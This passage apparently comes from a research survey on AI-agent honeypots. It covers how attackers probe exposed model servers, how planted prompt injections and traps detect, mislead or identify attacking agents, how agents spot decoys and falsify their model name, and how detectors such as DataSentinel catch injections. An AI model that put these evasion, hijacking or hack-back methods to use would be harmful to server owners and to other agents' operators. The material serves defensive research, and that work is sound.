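Failed attacks are weaker evidence that a service is safe. Attacks on Opus 4.5 in the competition succeeded 0.5% of the time. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would all fail 61% of the time. The choice of attack matters even more. A company that tested Muse-Spark-1.2 only with Yin and colleagues' generic template would have recorded no successes, although the tailored attacker succeeded in 61.9% of its attempts. Operators already know which model they run, so fingerprinting it tells them little about its safety. They need to test the complete service with attacks developed against that model, and repeat the tests when the model or its safeguards change.

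## What do decoy servers show about attackers' probing?

Decoy servers show what strangers actually do when they find a model on the open internet, whereas the experiments and competitions described so far show what attackers could do with a model's name. Most of these decoys imitate Ollama, free software for running language models on one's own computers. Ollama has no built-in password check, so anyone who can reach an exposed server can list its models and use them. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, lists nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers.

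The two academic studies give the fullest accounts of their methods. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, ran four decoys, two in a commercial data center in Frankfurt and two on the network of the Technical University of Denmark. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, ran one server that posed as 14 different AI services. They call this deployment a check that their software worked rather than a measurement study.

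Security companies have recorded more traffic, but they sell protection against the visitors they describe. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports on 14 decoys run by Vectoral, which sells fraud and abuse detection. GreyNoise sells threat intelligence. Zenity Labs is part of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and, according to its *Proof Over Prediction*, uses data from its decoys to write its product's detection rules.

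| Study | Decoys | Period | Traffic | Source addresses | Share reading model lists, versions or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elzer and colleagues | 4 | June 29 to September 20, 2026 (84 days) | 290,887 requests | 2,793 | 79% |
| Hammouchi and Lenzini | 1 server, 14 services | Eight weeks, May to July 2026 | 24,192 requests | 2,342 | 64% (model list or home page) |
| Lenhard | 14 | Four weeks from late October 2026 | 426,832 requests | 11,312 | 76.5% |
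| GreyNoise, largest campaign | Not stated | Eleven days from December 28, 2025 | 80,469 sessions | 2 | Not stated |
| Zenity Labs | Not stated | February 22 to June 3, 2026 | About 60,000 liveness or version checks and 31,000 catalog reads | More than 1,400 | Not stated |

The totals are hard to compare because GreyNoise counts sessions and the others count requests. A few busy programs also dominate the traffic. In Elzer and colleagues' study, the median address sent a decoy two or three requests, while one address sent 63,690 to a single decoy, more than a fifth of all the traffic they recorded. In Hammouchi and Lenzini's study, five networks sent 61% of the requests, and 71% of visitors sent only one request. The percentages in the last column therefore describe the busiest scanners better than the typical visitor.

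### Reading the catalog

Most visitors who want to know which model a server runs read its catalog, a page that lists the installed models. Ollama offers one list in its own format and another in the format that OpenAI made standard. In Elzer and colleagues' study, these two pages received 163,744 requests, or 56% of the total. Other pages give the software's version, the models currently in memory, and the details of each model. A visitor who sees "llama3.1:70b" on the list learns the model's family, version and size without analyzing any of its answers.

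Visitors can, however, make the catalog wrong. Elzer and colleagues recorded 29 attempts to create a custom model under the name of an official one. Lenhard also saw visitors try to replace the model behind a server, which would let them control the answers legitimate users receive. If such an attempt succeeded, the next visitor would see a familiar name but get a different model.

Fewer visitors ask the model to write anything, though the share varies between studies. Lenhard reports about 6% of addresses. In Elzer and colleagues' study, 1,013 of the 2,793 addresses (36%) used Ollama's main page for generating text. The difference may come from the decoys used. Some of Vectoral's decoys imitated other software, and many of their visitors were looking for passwords or for flaws in unrelated programs.

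Elzer and colleagues sorted the prompts they received by type. The most informative types were:

| Type of prompt | Number | Example | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 31,703 | What is 7 multiplied by 8? | Whether something behind the page can work out an answer |
| Repetition | 5,687 | Reply with only this number | Whether it follows instructions |
| Question about the model or system | 4,148 | What model are you exactly? | The name the model gives, or its system prompt |
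| Greeting | 2,988 | hi | Whether anything answers at all |
| Reversed string | 1,536 | Reverse the characters in "qhzxrrg" | How well it handles single letters |
| Memory test | 144 | Remember the word BANANA | Whether it uses earlier messages |

Sums made up 57% of all prompts, and questions about the model or system only 7%. Elzer and colleagues think the simple tasks probably confirm that the service works or give a rough idea of the model's ability. Weak models often misplace a character when reversing a string, because models read tokens rather than letters. The memory test checks how the service handles conversations. Model servers generally keep nothing between requests, so the visitor's software resends the earlier messages each time, and a correct answer shows that the model received them. A few visitors also offered the model tools, such as a file reader, which would show whether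 it could work as an agent.

Asking a model for its name is unreliable, as earlier sections showed, but so is the catalog on some servers. LiteLLM, another program that the decoys imitate, forwards requests to many providers under names that its operator chooses. One of Lenhard's visitors asked for the underlying model's name and added, "Do not repeat the alias I supplied." Such questions are still rare compared with catalog reads. Zenity Labs counted 446 questions from 57 addresses and about 31,000 catalog reads from about 1,000.

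The largest campaign GreyNoise recorded did not use a catalog. Two IP addresses tried more than 73 model names, from GPT-4o to Grok, apparently to find a misconfigured server that would forward their requests to a paid service. Their most common prompts were "hi" (32,716 times) and a question asking how many states there are in the United States (27,778 times). Another 17,979 prompts combined the states question with requests for the date and the model's name. *How many states are there in the United States?* (Stevens, 2026) reports the same question in decoy logs at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, but gives no counts.

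Bob Rudis of GreyNoise told IT Brew that early models in particular had trouble with the question, so the answer could help distinguish one model from another. But nearly any recent model will answer 50, so the question mostly confirms that a model is there unless the visitors also compare how the answers are worded.

### No sign of LLMmap

None of these studies reports a visitor sending LLMmap's eight questions or a similar set, though some individual questions overlap. Zenity Labs' visitors often asked who had made the model, and Elzer and colleagues recorded 19 harmful requests, including one for a methamphetamine recipe. The published logs show no sign that visitors compared the wording of several such answers, as LLMmap does.

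This is weak evidence that attackers don't use behavioral fingerprinting. The researchers did not search for it specifically, and the logs record visitors' questions but not what they do with the answers. A visitor could save ordinary replies and run a classifier on them later. More importantly, most of these decoys imitate servers that list their models, so visitors have little reason to use fingerprinting to identify them. A decoy customer-service chatbot with an undisclosed model would be a much better place to look for LLMmap.

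### Checking that the model is real

Visitors have good reason to suspect a decoy. Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems, reports in *Ollama Drama* that over 70% of the apparent Ollama hosts on Amazon's network offered 49 or more services each. No such host on the network of Hetzner, another hosting company, offered more than 26. Censys concluded that many of the Amazon hosts were decoys. After it excluded every host with more than 45 services, about 10,600 exposed Ollama services remained.

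The most common family of prompts on Vectoral's decoys was a riddle about a farmer with 30 sheep. All of them run away except 20 that stay in the barn, and the question is how many are left there. The numbers changed each time, which Lenhard takes as a precaution against canned responses. A saved answer will almost always be wrong. A simple program that subtracts the two numbers will also fail, because it will give 10 instead of 20.

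Another visitor gave the model a short code, b4k, and told it to reverse the code, add 3 to the digit and capitalize the letters. Those steps give K7B. No decoy could have this answer stored in advance, and the visitor's software can check it automatically.

Other tests are easier to pass. One client sent 6,408 requests for the product of 17 and 19, but its prompt also told the model to reply "ROUTER_OK 323", so a decoy could pass by copying the requested text. Some visitors don't seem to check the answer at all. CyberDesserts' *Inside the Scanners Hunting Exposed AI Infrastructure* (2026), a 72-hour study by a security website, describes a scanner that asked for the single word "pong". The decoy gave unrelated replies, yet the scanner returned about every 45 minutes for at least 21 hours. It may only have been testing whether the server accepted its requests and replied in the right format.

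Visitors can also improve their tests. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* recounts an April 2026 experiment in which a researcher made a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, pose as a powerful AI server. It answered each question with the closest match from 500 saved answers by a real Qwen3 model. In a month it received more than 113,000 requests. By the third week, a program identified as LLM-Scanner had added simple abstract questions, which Kaspersky says were meant to distinguish live models from canned replies. Kaspersky, which sells security software, gives no success rate for the new check.

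### How decoys answer

Elzer and colleagues built two versions of their decoy, neither with a real model behind it. The simple version always shows the same list of models and gives fixed replies. The responsive version remembers each visitor until 30 minutes pass without a request, and it updates the list if the visitor downloads or deletes a model. It answers common prompts from a dictionary of replies, and it can work out replies to sums and requests to repeat something.

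Answering too quickly can also reveal a decoy. Elzer and colleagues therefore timed a real Ollama server and copied its delays. Their decoys wait about 0.3 seconds to imitate startup and then another 2.1 to 2.9 seconds to imitate processing the prompt. If a visitor asks for a model that is not in memory, they add 52 to 54 seconds to imitate loading it. Simulated downloads take longer for larger models, reaching 512 seconds for one with 8 billion parameters.

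The two responsive decoys did not clearly attract more interest than the simple ones. They had 1,859 visitors, compared with 1,799 for the simple ones. Visitors came back to the responsive decoys slightly more often (69% against 63%), but the simple ones received 70% of all requests. Elzer and colleagues link the extra traffic to programs that kept retrying. A visitor who gets a useless answer may try again, so a high request count does not show that a decoy is convincing. The study could not count the most important group here, the visitors who noticed the decoy and left.

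Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy server, InferD, replies only with prepared answers. Each type of page has its own pool, with 40 to 60 answers for text generation and 15 to 20 for model lists. For each request, the software picks one and changes small details such as the identification number and token count. Hammouchi and Lenzini decided against a real model because it would cost money, make the results hard to reproduce and give attackers a working model to misuse. The operating system also blocks every new outgoing connection, so a visitor could not use the decoy to attack anyone else even if its software had a flaw.

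A visitor can detect such a pool by asking the same question repeatedly. If the pool holds N equally likely answers, the chance that n requests produce at least one repeat is

1 − (1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N) … (1 − (n − 1)/N)

With 50 answers, nine requests give a 53% chance of a repeat. A real model may also repeat itself on a short question, so the visitor should ask for something longer, such as a story, and ignore small changes in the text.

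Hammouchi and Lenzini acknowledge several easier ways to recognize InferD. It can't solve new problems, so the sheep riddle would probably expose it. It answers in milliseconds, whereas a real model takes seconds, and it lacks the copied delays that Elzer and colleagues used. Its security certificate may also differ from the real provider's. Hammouchi and Lenzini accept these weaknesses because they expect only a small minority of visitors to test for reasoning. That was a reasonable assumption for scanners in mid-2026, but by autumn reasoning tests were the most common kind of prompt on Vectoral's decoys.

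### Who is asking?

A request for a model list doesn't reveal the visitor's purpose. Services such as Shodan read the same pages to index the internet, and a substantial share of Hammouchi and Lenzini's visitors came from known scanning services. In the 72-hour study, seven IP addresses running the same software sent 75.7% of the traffic. Their requests openly named the software and went through a list of 491 page addresses. CyberDesserts sorted its visitors into five classes and judged only one, programs searching for passwords and keys, to be clearly malicious.

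Companies have to infer motives from indirect signs. GreyNoise saw one campaign that tried to exploit a flaw by making the decoys contact outside servers. It thought security researchers were probably responsible, because the tools were standard ones for finding bugs. It attributed another campaign, which asked only harmless questions, to a "professional threat actor" because the two addresses it came from had a record of attacking other software. Both judgments are plausible but uncertain, since attackers use the same bug-finding tools and the second judgment is based mainly on the addresses' history rather than the questions.

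A clean reputation can be misleading too. As evidence that much of the scanning is malicious, Zenity Labs notes that security services had flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three other visitors who tried to use decoys as the model behind hacking agents or related tools. Security services had flagged none of their addresses, although their intentions were much clearer than a scanner's.

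Visitors' behavior after the first checks is better evidence of their aims. Many seem to want free computing, and Stevens suspected the same of those who asked about the number of states. According to Kaspersky, visitors to the Raspberry Pi tried to get it to write an erotic novel and process the technical documents for a microprocessor. Zenity found that one group, which ran several agents, had added a decoy to its list of backup models and switched to it when its paid credits ran out.

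Other attackers may want to sell the access. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes 35,000 sessions on decoys run by Pillar Security, an AI security vendor. In their account, scanners first find exposed servers. Two to eight hours later, computers linked to an online marketplace test which models respond and how well. The marketplace then sells access to models at discounts of 40% to 60%. Some customers of the discount resellers discussed earlier could therefore be using hijacked servers.

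One of GreyNoise's two addresses, which accounted for 30,514 sessions, is in the range that Cohen and Fogel link to the marketplace, so GreyNoise's "threat actor" may have been testing goods for resale. The link is not conclusive, because the range contains 256 addresses and a hosting company can rent them to different customers.

Some visitors are clearly intruders. Three addresses sent Hammouchi and Lenzini 601 requests that each carried a hidden program. On a real LiteLLM server, the program would have searched for passwords and keys and sent them back inside an ordinary-looking reply. Three days after the first version arrived, a larger version arrived that could also search Microsoft's cloud service. The security software company Sekoia reports that one intruder stole credentials from a decoy running Flowise, a program for building AI agents, and tried to turn its agent into an assistant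 for further attacks.

Intruders sometimes try to identify the model during these break-ins. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes intruders who entered LiteLLM decoys with the software's default key. They requested a model under the name gpt-3.5-turbo and told it to output only its specific model name. In the same sessions, they tried to read the server's master key from memory. Wiz explains that knowing which provider is behind the server helps an intruder decide whether to steal the key, use up the owner's quota or move on.

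These visitors mainly use the model's name to judge what the server is worth. The logs contain little sign that they use it to choose a jailbreak or prompt injection suited to the model, which is the use that papers on fingerprinting usually have in mind. Lenhard saw jailbreak attempts from only about 33 of 11,312 addresses. Visitors who want a model that doesn't refuse can also download an abliterated one onto the server, which is easier than jailbreaking. Elzer and colleagues recorded 501 requests to download such models onto the decoys.

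Honeytokens could have given clearer evidence of intent, because an honest scanner has no reason to use a stolen key. InferD can recognize planted keys and can put canaries in some of its replies, but nobody used a planted key and no canary came back. This is weak evidence about how common credential theft is, because Hammouchi and Lenzini had not yet placed the keys where thieves look for them and ran only one server for eight weeks. They add that the most capable visitors may have noticed the prepared answers and left.

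### The 172 borrowed identities

Elzer and colleagues found a small group of requests that bear directly on fingerprinting. All 172 system prompts they found on Ollama's main page for generating text told the model to pretend to be Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM-5.2, two highly capable models. The researchers class this as role-playing and do not say what the senders wanted, so any explanation is conjecture.

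A reseller might use such a prompt to pass off a small hijacked model as an expensive one, which would fit the marketplace that Cohen and Fogel describe. Judging by Tian's results, the prompt would fool a customer who asked the model to identify itself, but a test based on obscure facts or random numbers might still reveal the substitution.

The senders may also have been checking whether the server obeys system prompts. A false name is a convenient test because the reply shows immediately whether the instruction worked. They may instead have believed that a model writes better code when told to act as a better programmer.

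The number of requests doesn't favor any of these explanations. A reseller would have to send the prompt with every request, so customers' questions should appear beside it. Someone testing the server would more likely follow the prompt with a question about the model's name. Elzer and colleagues have released the recorded requests with the addresses disguised, so other researchers can check which kind of question came with the 172 prompts.

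## Can defenders tell that an intruder is an AI agent?

Most visitors to the decoy model servers sent fixed requests and gave little sign of what was controlling them. Defenders can learn more by planting a decoy instruction, which a fixed script can't follow. If a visitor follows it, a language model or a person has probably read it, and the speed of the reply helps to show which.

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, tested this idea for Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI. One of their decoy instructions describes a secret command that has to end with the name of the first US president. The word "Washington" appears nowhere in the text, so a script can't simply copy it. A person could supply it, but would need several seconds to read the instruction and type the answer. Reworr and Volkov also built attacking agents on GPT-4o, which typically replied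 within 1.7 seconds. Only the combination of the two tests points to an agent:

| Visitor | Follows the instruction? | Replies within 1.7 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | No | Usually |
| Person | Possibly | No |
| Agent built on GPT-4o | Often | Usually |

Palisade's 1.7-second limit is probably too strict for newer agents. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) includes the log of an attack by the model Kimi-K3, whose requests in one stretch came five to nine seconds apart. Palisade's speed test would have classed it as a person. But Kimi-K3 was writing a paragraph each time, including one of about 60 words in nine seconds, which is faster than any person can type. A defender should therefore compare the delay with the amount of text.

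### One visit, step by step

Drosera, an open-source honeypot for websites, shows how a defender might use a decoy instruction. When a visitor requests the home page, Drosera creates a ticket for that visitor and puts it in a notice that people don't normally see. The notice asks AI assistants and other automated visitors to register by requesting an address that contains the ticket. It also asks them to send a sentence describing what they are working on.

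The agent fetches several more pages at regular intervals and never loads the images. This suggests no human is browsing, but a simple script would do the same. Then the agent requests the registration address. The ticket carries a signature that Drosera computed with a secret key, so the agent could not have invented it, and Drosera can tell which visitor received it. Drosera can now lead the agent into an endless maze of generated pages. If the agent also tries a fake password it found on the site, Drosera has evidence of bad intent.

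Drosera keeps a separate score for each of these conclusions:

| Score | Evidence that raises it |
|---|---|
| Automation | Fast or regular requests, images not loaded |
| Language-model control | Following the notice, or openly identifying itself as an AI agent |
| Hostility | Searching for secrets, attempting an attack, using a planted password |

A single suspicion score would not distinguish between automation, language-model control and hostility. A search engine's crawler should score high only on automation, while a scripted attack should score high on both automation and hostility. A harmless AI research assistant might score high on automation and language-model control but not on hostility.

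In *Let's Build Together*, Drosera's creator, Trent (2026), describes a returned ticket as close to proof that a language model is present. This slightly overstates the evidence, because some scanners collect anything that looks like a web address and could request the registration page without understanding the notice. A sensible sentence about the visitor's purpose would be better evidence. Self-identification is weaker evidence, since any script can send an agent's name.

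Trent also acknowledges that he chose the weight of each signal by reasoning, because he had no real agent traffic to test the weights on. He notes too that people who turn off JavaScript mistakenly get a high automation score.

### Silent agents and obedient assistants

An agent that ignores the notice looks the same to Drosera as a careful script. Suppose that 10% of a site's visitors are agents and that 40% of agents follow the notice. If a visitor doesn't follow it, the chance that the visitor is an agent falls only from 10% to about 6%:

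(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9) ≈ 0.06

If an intruder ignores planted instructions, that is only weak evidence that it isn't an AI agent, unless the defender knows that most agents follow such instructions. The share of agents that follow them will change as developers train models to resist instructions from web pages.

A positive result doesn't show that the visitor is an intruder. Drosera's notice is addressed to AI assistants, so an assistant summarizing the site for a customer may register. Someone could also copy the notice into a chatbot and follow the chatbot's advice, in which case a model read the text but a person was in control. Defenders need separate evidence of hostility, such as the use of a honeytoken.

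### What Palisade caught

Reworr and Volkov ran decoys at ten internet addresses in various countries. The decoys imitated poorly secured servers that accept remote logins, and they had decoy instructions in the login message, some files and the output of common commands. A visitor that followed an instruction received a second one, designed to make it reveal its system prompt.

In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents. One visitor followed the instructions with a median delay of 1.7 seconds but did not reveal its system prompt. Another often waited more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was more likely a person.

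According to the latest count on Palisade Research's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the decoys had logged 16,629,593 interactions by December 2025. Fourteen of these passed the instruction test, and three of those also passed the speed test. The 14 came from seven addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate agents.

This is less than one potential agent per million interactions. The share of attackers using AI could be higher, because a single script can make thousands of attempts and the count leaves out agents that ignored the instructions. The decoys also covered only one type of server. Most importantly, the figures stop before criminals began using the attack agent ARTEX in 2026, so they provide little evidence of how common AI-driven intruders are now.

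daily.dev's *Catching AI red teamers in the wild* describes another likely catch, on a decoy website that also contained planted instructions. One visitor made 58 requests in 19 minutes through Tor, a network that hides users' addresses. It switched between tools, extracted fake passwords from comments in the page code and changed its approach partway through. An agent is a plausible explanation, but a well-written script can do some of these things too. By Drosera's standard, unusual timing and a change of tools would count only as signs of automation.

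### Traps for older models

Two laboratory studies went beyond detection and tried to stop the attacking agents. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built Mantis, a system that places a decoy that is easy to break into beside the real target. Mantis acts only after a visitor breaks into the decoy, which is good evidence of hostile intent. The decoy's reply then includes a prompt injection that people can't see on an ordinary screen.

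One version of the injection sends the agent into a fake file system with endless folders. The other gets it to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine. The researchers tested three attack agents, mainly with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three practice machines rated "very easy". Without Mantis, the agents succeeded in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the agent, model and machine. With Mantis, they succeeded in less than 3%, and the trap worked in about 95%.

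Easy targets made the test harder for Mantis because they gave the agent less reason to attack the decoy first. Even so, the result applies only to 2024 models and to agents that did not expect deception. Agents that entered the endless folders never tried to leave, even when each listing had thousands of entries.

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents CHeaT, a tool with 15 techniques, most of which don't need prompt injection. Many use false information, such as a file claiming that a server has no weaknesses or a log that mentions a nonexistent server. CHeaT also includes honeytokens designed for language models, which are decoy passwords containing unusual characters that people and models copy differently. The password an intruder enters can therefore show whether a person or a model read the decoy.

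The researchers planted 249 messages in 17 kinds of places, such as file names and web pages. They showed the messages to three attack agents, each run with four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. The average success rate ranged from 55% to 68% across the models. Adding a prompt injection often made a technique less effective, because the model or the company's filters recognized it as manipulation.

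They then planted ten traps on each of 11 practice machines and attacked each machine three times, using an agent called PentestGPT with GPT-4o. The agent never got in. The paper reports this as 100% protection, but the same agent had failed to enter four of the machines even without the traps, so the seven it had entered at least once are the better test.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also tried agents that knew about the traps. A warning in the system prompt cut the traps' success rate from 84% to 1%, but the agent then mistook 94% of harmless data for traps, which would make it almost useless for attacking anything. A combination of several detection methods worked better. It reduced the success rate to 14.2% and wrongly rejected 25% of harmless data. Even so, if an agent meets ten traps and its chance of falling for each is independent, it will probably fall for at least one:

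1 − (1 − 0.142)¹⁰ ≈ 78%

In practice, an agent that recognizes one trap may become more suspicious of the rest, so the true figure could be lower.

### Newer agents

Newer models are better at breaking into systems, but false information can still mislead them. In October 2026, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* reported on nine deceptive techniques and seven models, including GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek. Tracebit, which sells such traps, gave each agent limited access to a practice environment on Amazon's cloud and up to two hours to reach as many objectives as it could. The comparison runs already contained ordinary canaries, so any difference came from the added deceptions.

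With all nine techniques in place, OpenAI's Astra model ran for nearly nine times as long and completed fewer than half as many objectives. The running time includes whatever the agent did after reaching an objective, so it may not have taken nine times as long to break in. GLM 5.3 did recognize that one fake service was effectively endless.

One of the most effective traps was a fake security report that described real targets as canaries. Some agents believed it and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited. But Astra reached its objectives sooner with the report than without it. Defenders should therefore test a deception on several models before relying on it.

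Agents can also recognize decoys if their prompts tell them what to look for. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) compared two versions of an attack agent that differed only in their prompts. The version without guidance identified 19% of the decoys. The version whose prompt explained the known signs of decoys identified 97% and wrongly flagged the real service only 0.7% of the time. Both versions had nearly the same evidence, so the first had mostly failed to interpret it. The decoys were well-known open-source programs whose signs researchers had already published, so a custom-built decoy would probably be harder to recognize.

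An attacker can save money by avoiding targets it suspects are decoys, even when it isn't sure. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ranks possible targets and skips or abandons those that look like decoys. If such agents become common, honeypots will record fewer of the most capable intruders. Defenders might then benefit from making real machines look like decoys, as Tracebit's fake report did.

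Recognizing a decoy instruction doesn't always stop an agent from responding to it. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues put a prompt injection on a fake server to get agents to report which model they were running. They tested Claude Opus 5 and two models each from the GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 families. Across 30 runs, the agents sent 27 responses but never gave their own names. Some responses were empty, some contained "test-model", and others repeated a false name from the injection.

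The researchers examined the agents' reasoning in 21 of those runs, leaving out nine in which the server's address had revealed the trap. In all 21, the agent recognized the text as a prompt injection, and in 12 it concluded that the server was a honeypot or trap. The agents kept attacking but told their operators, and one warned that the page was "designed to harvest AI-agent fingerprints". A decoy instruction may therefore still reveal that a language model is present, but it also exposes the decoy.

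### Which model is driving the intruder?

Defenders who know which model and software an intruder uses can link attacks and test their systems against the same combination. In one campaign, the security company Palo Alto Networks identified DeepSeek and a program called Hermes Agent because the attacker had accidentally exposed their own logs. Normally, defenders see only what arrives at the server and can't question the model directly the way LLMmap does.

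Pasquini and colleagues built a system called Shibboleth, which requires an agent to provide identifying information to obtain something it is trying to get. In one trap, a fake server offers passwords for electrical substations. To connect, the agent must enter its model's name in what looks like an ordinary technical field. To receive the passwords, it must also write several short work records. The agents gave their true names in 14 of 15 runs on this server, and none treated the request as hostile during the attack.

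The researchers measure how revealing a step g is by comparing what different attackers enter there:

δ(g) = E[TV(g(c), g(c′))]

Here c and c′ are two different combinations of model and software, and g(c) is the distribution of what c enters. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. E is the average over pairs of combinations. Opening a home page scores close to 0 because every agent does it in much the same way, while writing a paragraph scores higher.

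In the main experiment, 15 models carried out seven kinds of attack task. About a third of runs included at least one false model name. One agent running Grok 4.6 entered 69 different strings, and 13 of the 15 models at some point gave the name of an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Shibboleth therefore ignores a list of names that models often give falsely and takes the first plausible other name. This method was correct in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for always taking the first name.

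If there is no usable name, Shibboleth examines the writing. It counts short sequences of characters, gives more weight to distinctive ones, and averages the results into a list of numbers f. It then picks the known model m whose stored average T is most similar, after subtracting the overall average μ from both:

best match = argmax_m cos(f − μ, T_m − μ)

Using writing alone, the classifier identified the right model 36% to 54% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. Using both names and writing, it was right 90% to 92% of the time, even on types of task it had not been trained on.

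An attacker can defeat the first method by telling the agent to lie about its name. When the researchers told six models to use a false name, the agents did so in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of the combined method fell to 8%. Identifying the model from its writing alone still worked 77% of the time. Pasquini and colleagues suggest believing a name only if Shibboleth has writing samples from that model, which raised accuracy to 79%. However, none of the false names they chose were among the 15 models. An agent that claimed to be one of the 15 would still get past this rule, so defenders should also check whether the writing fits the name.

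The harness, the software that runs the model and its tools, leaves its own traces. Some harnesses hide parts of passwords before the model reads them, so the agent later tries an incomplete password. Harnesses also differ in how long they wait for a slow server. A trap based on such details correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs, without any question about identity.

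Shibboleth has had only a small trial on the open internet. The trial recorded some real attacks, including one that Shibboleth attributed to DeepSeek-V4.1, a model outside the original 15. Pasquini and colleagues also discuss another system, Trace, which identified the model family from an intruder's commands in 98% of sessions. That test covered seven families, with one model from each, and a single attack scenario.

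### Traps that strike back

Some defenders also want to run their own code on the intruder's machine. The security company NebuSec demonstrated this in November 2026 with ArtexPot, a set of seven honeypots aimed at ARTEX. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes ARTEX as an open-source security-testing agent that criminals have also adopted. The FBI warned that some intruders using it had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Microsoft reported that state-sponsored groups were using it too.

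Each trap offers ARTEX something useful, such as a password, in a form that causes the agent's own software to run NebuSec's code. In laboratory tests with DeepSeek and GPT-5.6, six of the traps worked in 33 of 36 runs, and a seventh, which NebuSec designed later, worked in all eight of its runs. NebuSec counted a run as successful only if the agent's machine completed four tasks using code written after the connection began. Direct prompt injection, which the Mantis team had relied on two years earlier, failed in all eight attempts.

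These figures apply to one version of ARTEX with its default settings. That version kept the operator's passwords in the same place as the software that handled files from the target. An operator who ran each attack in an isolated environment without passwords would lose much less, even if the trap worked.

NebuSec warns that unauthorized hacking back is illegal in many jurisdictions. Hacking back could also harm the wrong person, because an intruder may be working from an earlier victim's computer. Trent objects even to steering an intruder's agent with prompt injection. He argues that the agent is someone else's software, often acting for a person who doesn't know what it is doing, and that hijacking it would be the same act Drosera is meant to detect. Drosera therefore rejects any bait that tries to override an agent's instructions, obtain its passwords or make it run code.

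Supporters of these traps reply that the intruder chooses to attack. Mantis waits until the visitor has broken into a decoy, and NebuSec says its public honeypot collects only basic information and then disconnects. These precautions reduce the risk of harming an innocent visitor, but they don't establish who owns the attacking machine or give the defender permission to enter it. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge the legal and ethical problems and offer the endless folders as an alternative, since those waste the agent's time without breaking into anything.

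Traps that only collect what an agent sends avoid the clearest legal problem, but they still involve deception. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues concede that their requests for a model's name are not clearly distinct from prompt injections. Drosera's notice also prompts someone else's agent to do something its owner never requested, and it omits the fact that registering will mark the visitor as a language model.

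## Can planted instructions reveal a hijacked agent?

An organization controls its own agents' instructions, documents and tools, so it can use them to plant tests that a hijacked agent is likely to fail. It has little control over what an outside intruder's agent reads.

Suppose a company's agent opens an email containing a prompt injection and starts following the sender's instructions. One warning sign would be the agent no longer doing something the company secretly told it to do, such as repeating a code. Another would be the agent doing something it never should, such as logging in with a fake password left as bait. Neither sign is certain, because agents sometimes take the bait without having been hijacked, and hijacked agents sometimes ignore it.

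### Repeating a secret code

Known-answer detection looks for the first sign in a separate detector model rather than in the agent. Before the agent reads a text, the defender gives the text to the detector with an instruction to repeat a secret code once and ignore the text that follows. The defender picks the code at random, so an attacker can't write it into the text in advance. If the code is missing from the answer, the detector has probably followed an instruction in the text, and the agent might do the same. *PromptLocate* (2025) traces the idea to a social media post.

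*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the code DGDSGNH and a favorable film review. Given the review alone, the detector answers DGDSGNH, so the defender accepts the text. When the text also includes an instruction to say whether a second, hostile review is positive or negative, the detector answers "negative" and leaves out the code, so the defender rejects the text before the agent sees it.

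The method can fail if the attacker wants the application to do its usual kind of task but get the wrong answer. Suppose the company's application labels film reviews as positive or negative, and an attacker wants it to label a hostile review positive. The application already judges the review, so the attacker only needs wording that leads the model to the wrong label, not a new instruction. Because the review contains no instruction for the detector to follow, the detector repeats the code and the defender accepts the text.

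Liu and colleagues found that an ordinary model is a mediocre detector, and that a model trained to resist prompt injection is a very poor one. In one experiment, they used a resistant model as both the detector and the application's model. The detector missed 99% of the attack texts, and 5% of those it missed got the application to do the attacker's task.

They therefore trained a detector, DataSentinel, to be unusually easy to hijack. The training is a contest between the detector and a simulated attacker:

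min_g { max_c [ −ℓ(k, g(c)) − α ℓ(y, f(c)) ] + β ℓ(k, g(t)) }

Here g is the detector, f is the application's model, k is the code, c is a text containing an attack, t is a clean text and y is the answer the attacker wants from the application. The loss ℓ is small when a model is likely to give the stated answer, and α and β weight the terms. The attacker looks for a text c that makes the detector repeat the code and the application answer y. Training then adjusts the detector so that it fails to repeat the code for c but still repeats it for t. Liu and colleagues alternated these steps for three rounds, averaging over many tasks. This took about three hours on one graphics processor.

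They compared DataSentinel with plain known-answer detection on seven tasks, including spam detection and summarization:

| Error | Plain known-answer detection | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Clean texts wrongly flagged | 1% to 10%, depending on the task | 0% to 1% |
| Misses, existing optimized attack | 0% to 21% | 0% to 1% |
| Misses, attack optimized against the detector, different tasks | 18% to 53% | 0% to 6% |
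| Misses, attack optimized against the detector, same task | 93% | 87% |

The last row covers cases like the film-review application, where the application's task and the attacker's task both called for a judgment of positive or negative. Across all nine existing attacks, DataSentinel missed at most 7% for any combination of attack and task.

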